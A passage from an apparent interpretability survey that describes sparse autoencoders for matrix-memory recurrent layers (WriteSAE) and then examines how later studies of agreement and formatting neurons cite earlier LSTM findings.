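Some recent language models have recurrent layers again, but their memory is a matrix instead of a vector. In Gated DeltaNet layers, each token adds a matrix formed by multiplying two vectors, and later tokens read from the accumulated matrix. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are matrices of the same form, so that one entry can replace what a token writes. Replacing a write with the matching entry changed the predictions less than deleting it in 92.4% of cases in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 88.1% in Mamba-2-370M. Comparing replacement with deletion is a fairly weak test, and the result was at chance in a larger Qwen model. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared fewer than 1% of their entries, so the entries are less like fixed units than the number units that recurred across the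 Italian LSTMs.

### Citations of the LSTM studies

Later studies of agreement are the most likely to credit the work on LSTMs. Yao and colleagues write that Giulianelli, Lakretz and their coauthors "identified components or circuits in these models which implemented number agreement". *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* cites an earlier finding that "agreement neurons are sparse in LSTMs". On sentiment, Tigges and colleagues credit Radford and colleagues with "finding a sentiment neuron which implies a linear representation of sentiment".

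The studies of formatting put less emphasis on this connection. Gurnee and colleagues mention LSTMs only when discussing the length of a model's output, and they don't mention the line-length cell. Gao and colleagues cite neither the quotation cell nor the sentiment neuron, although they thank Alec Radford, who led the sentiment study, for discussions and feedback. Shilov and colleagues cite no LSTM studies, even though their groups include neurons for agreement and closing parentheses.
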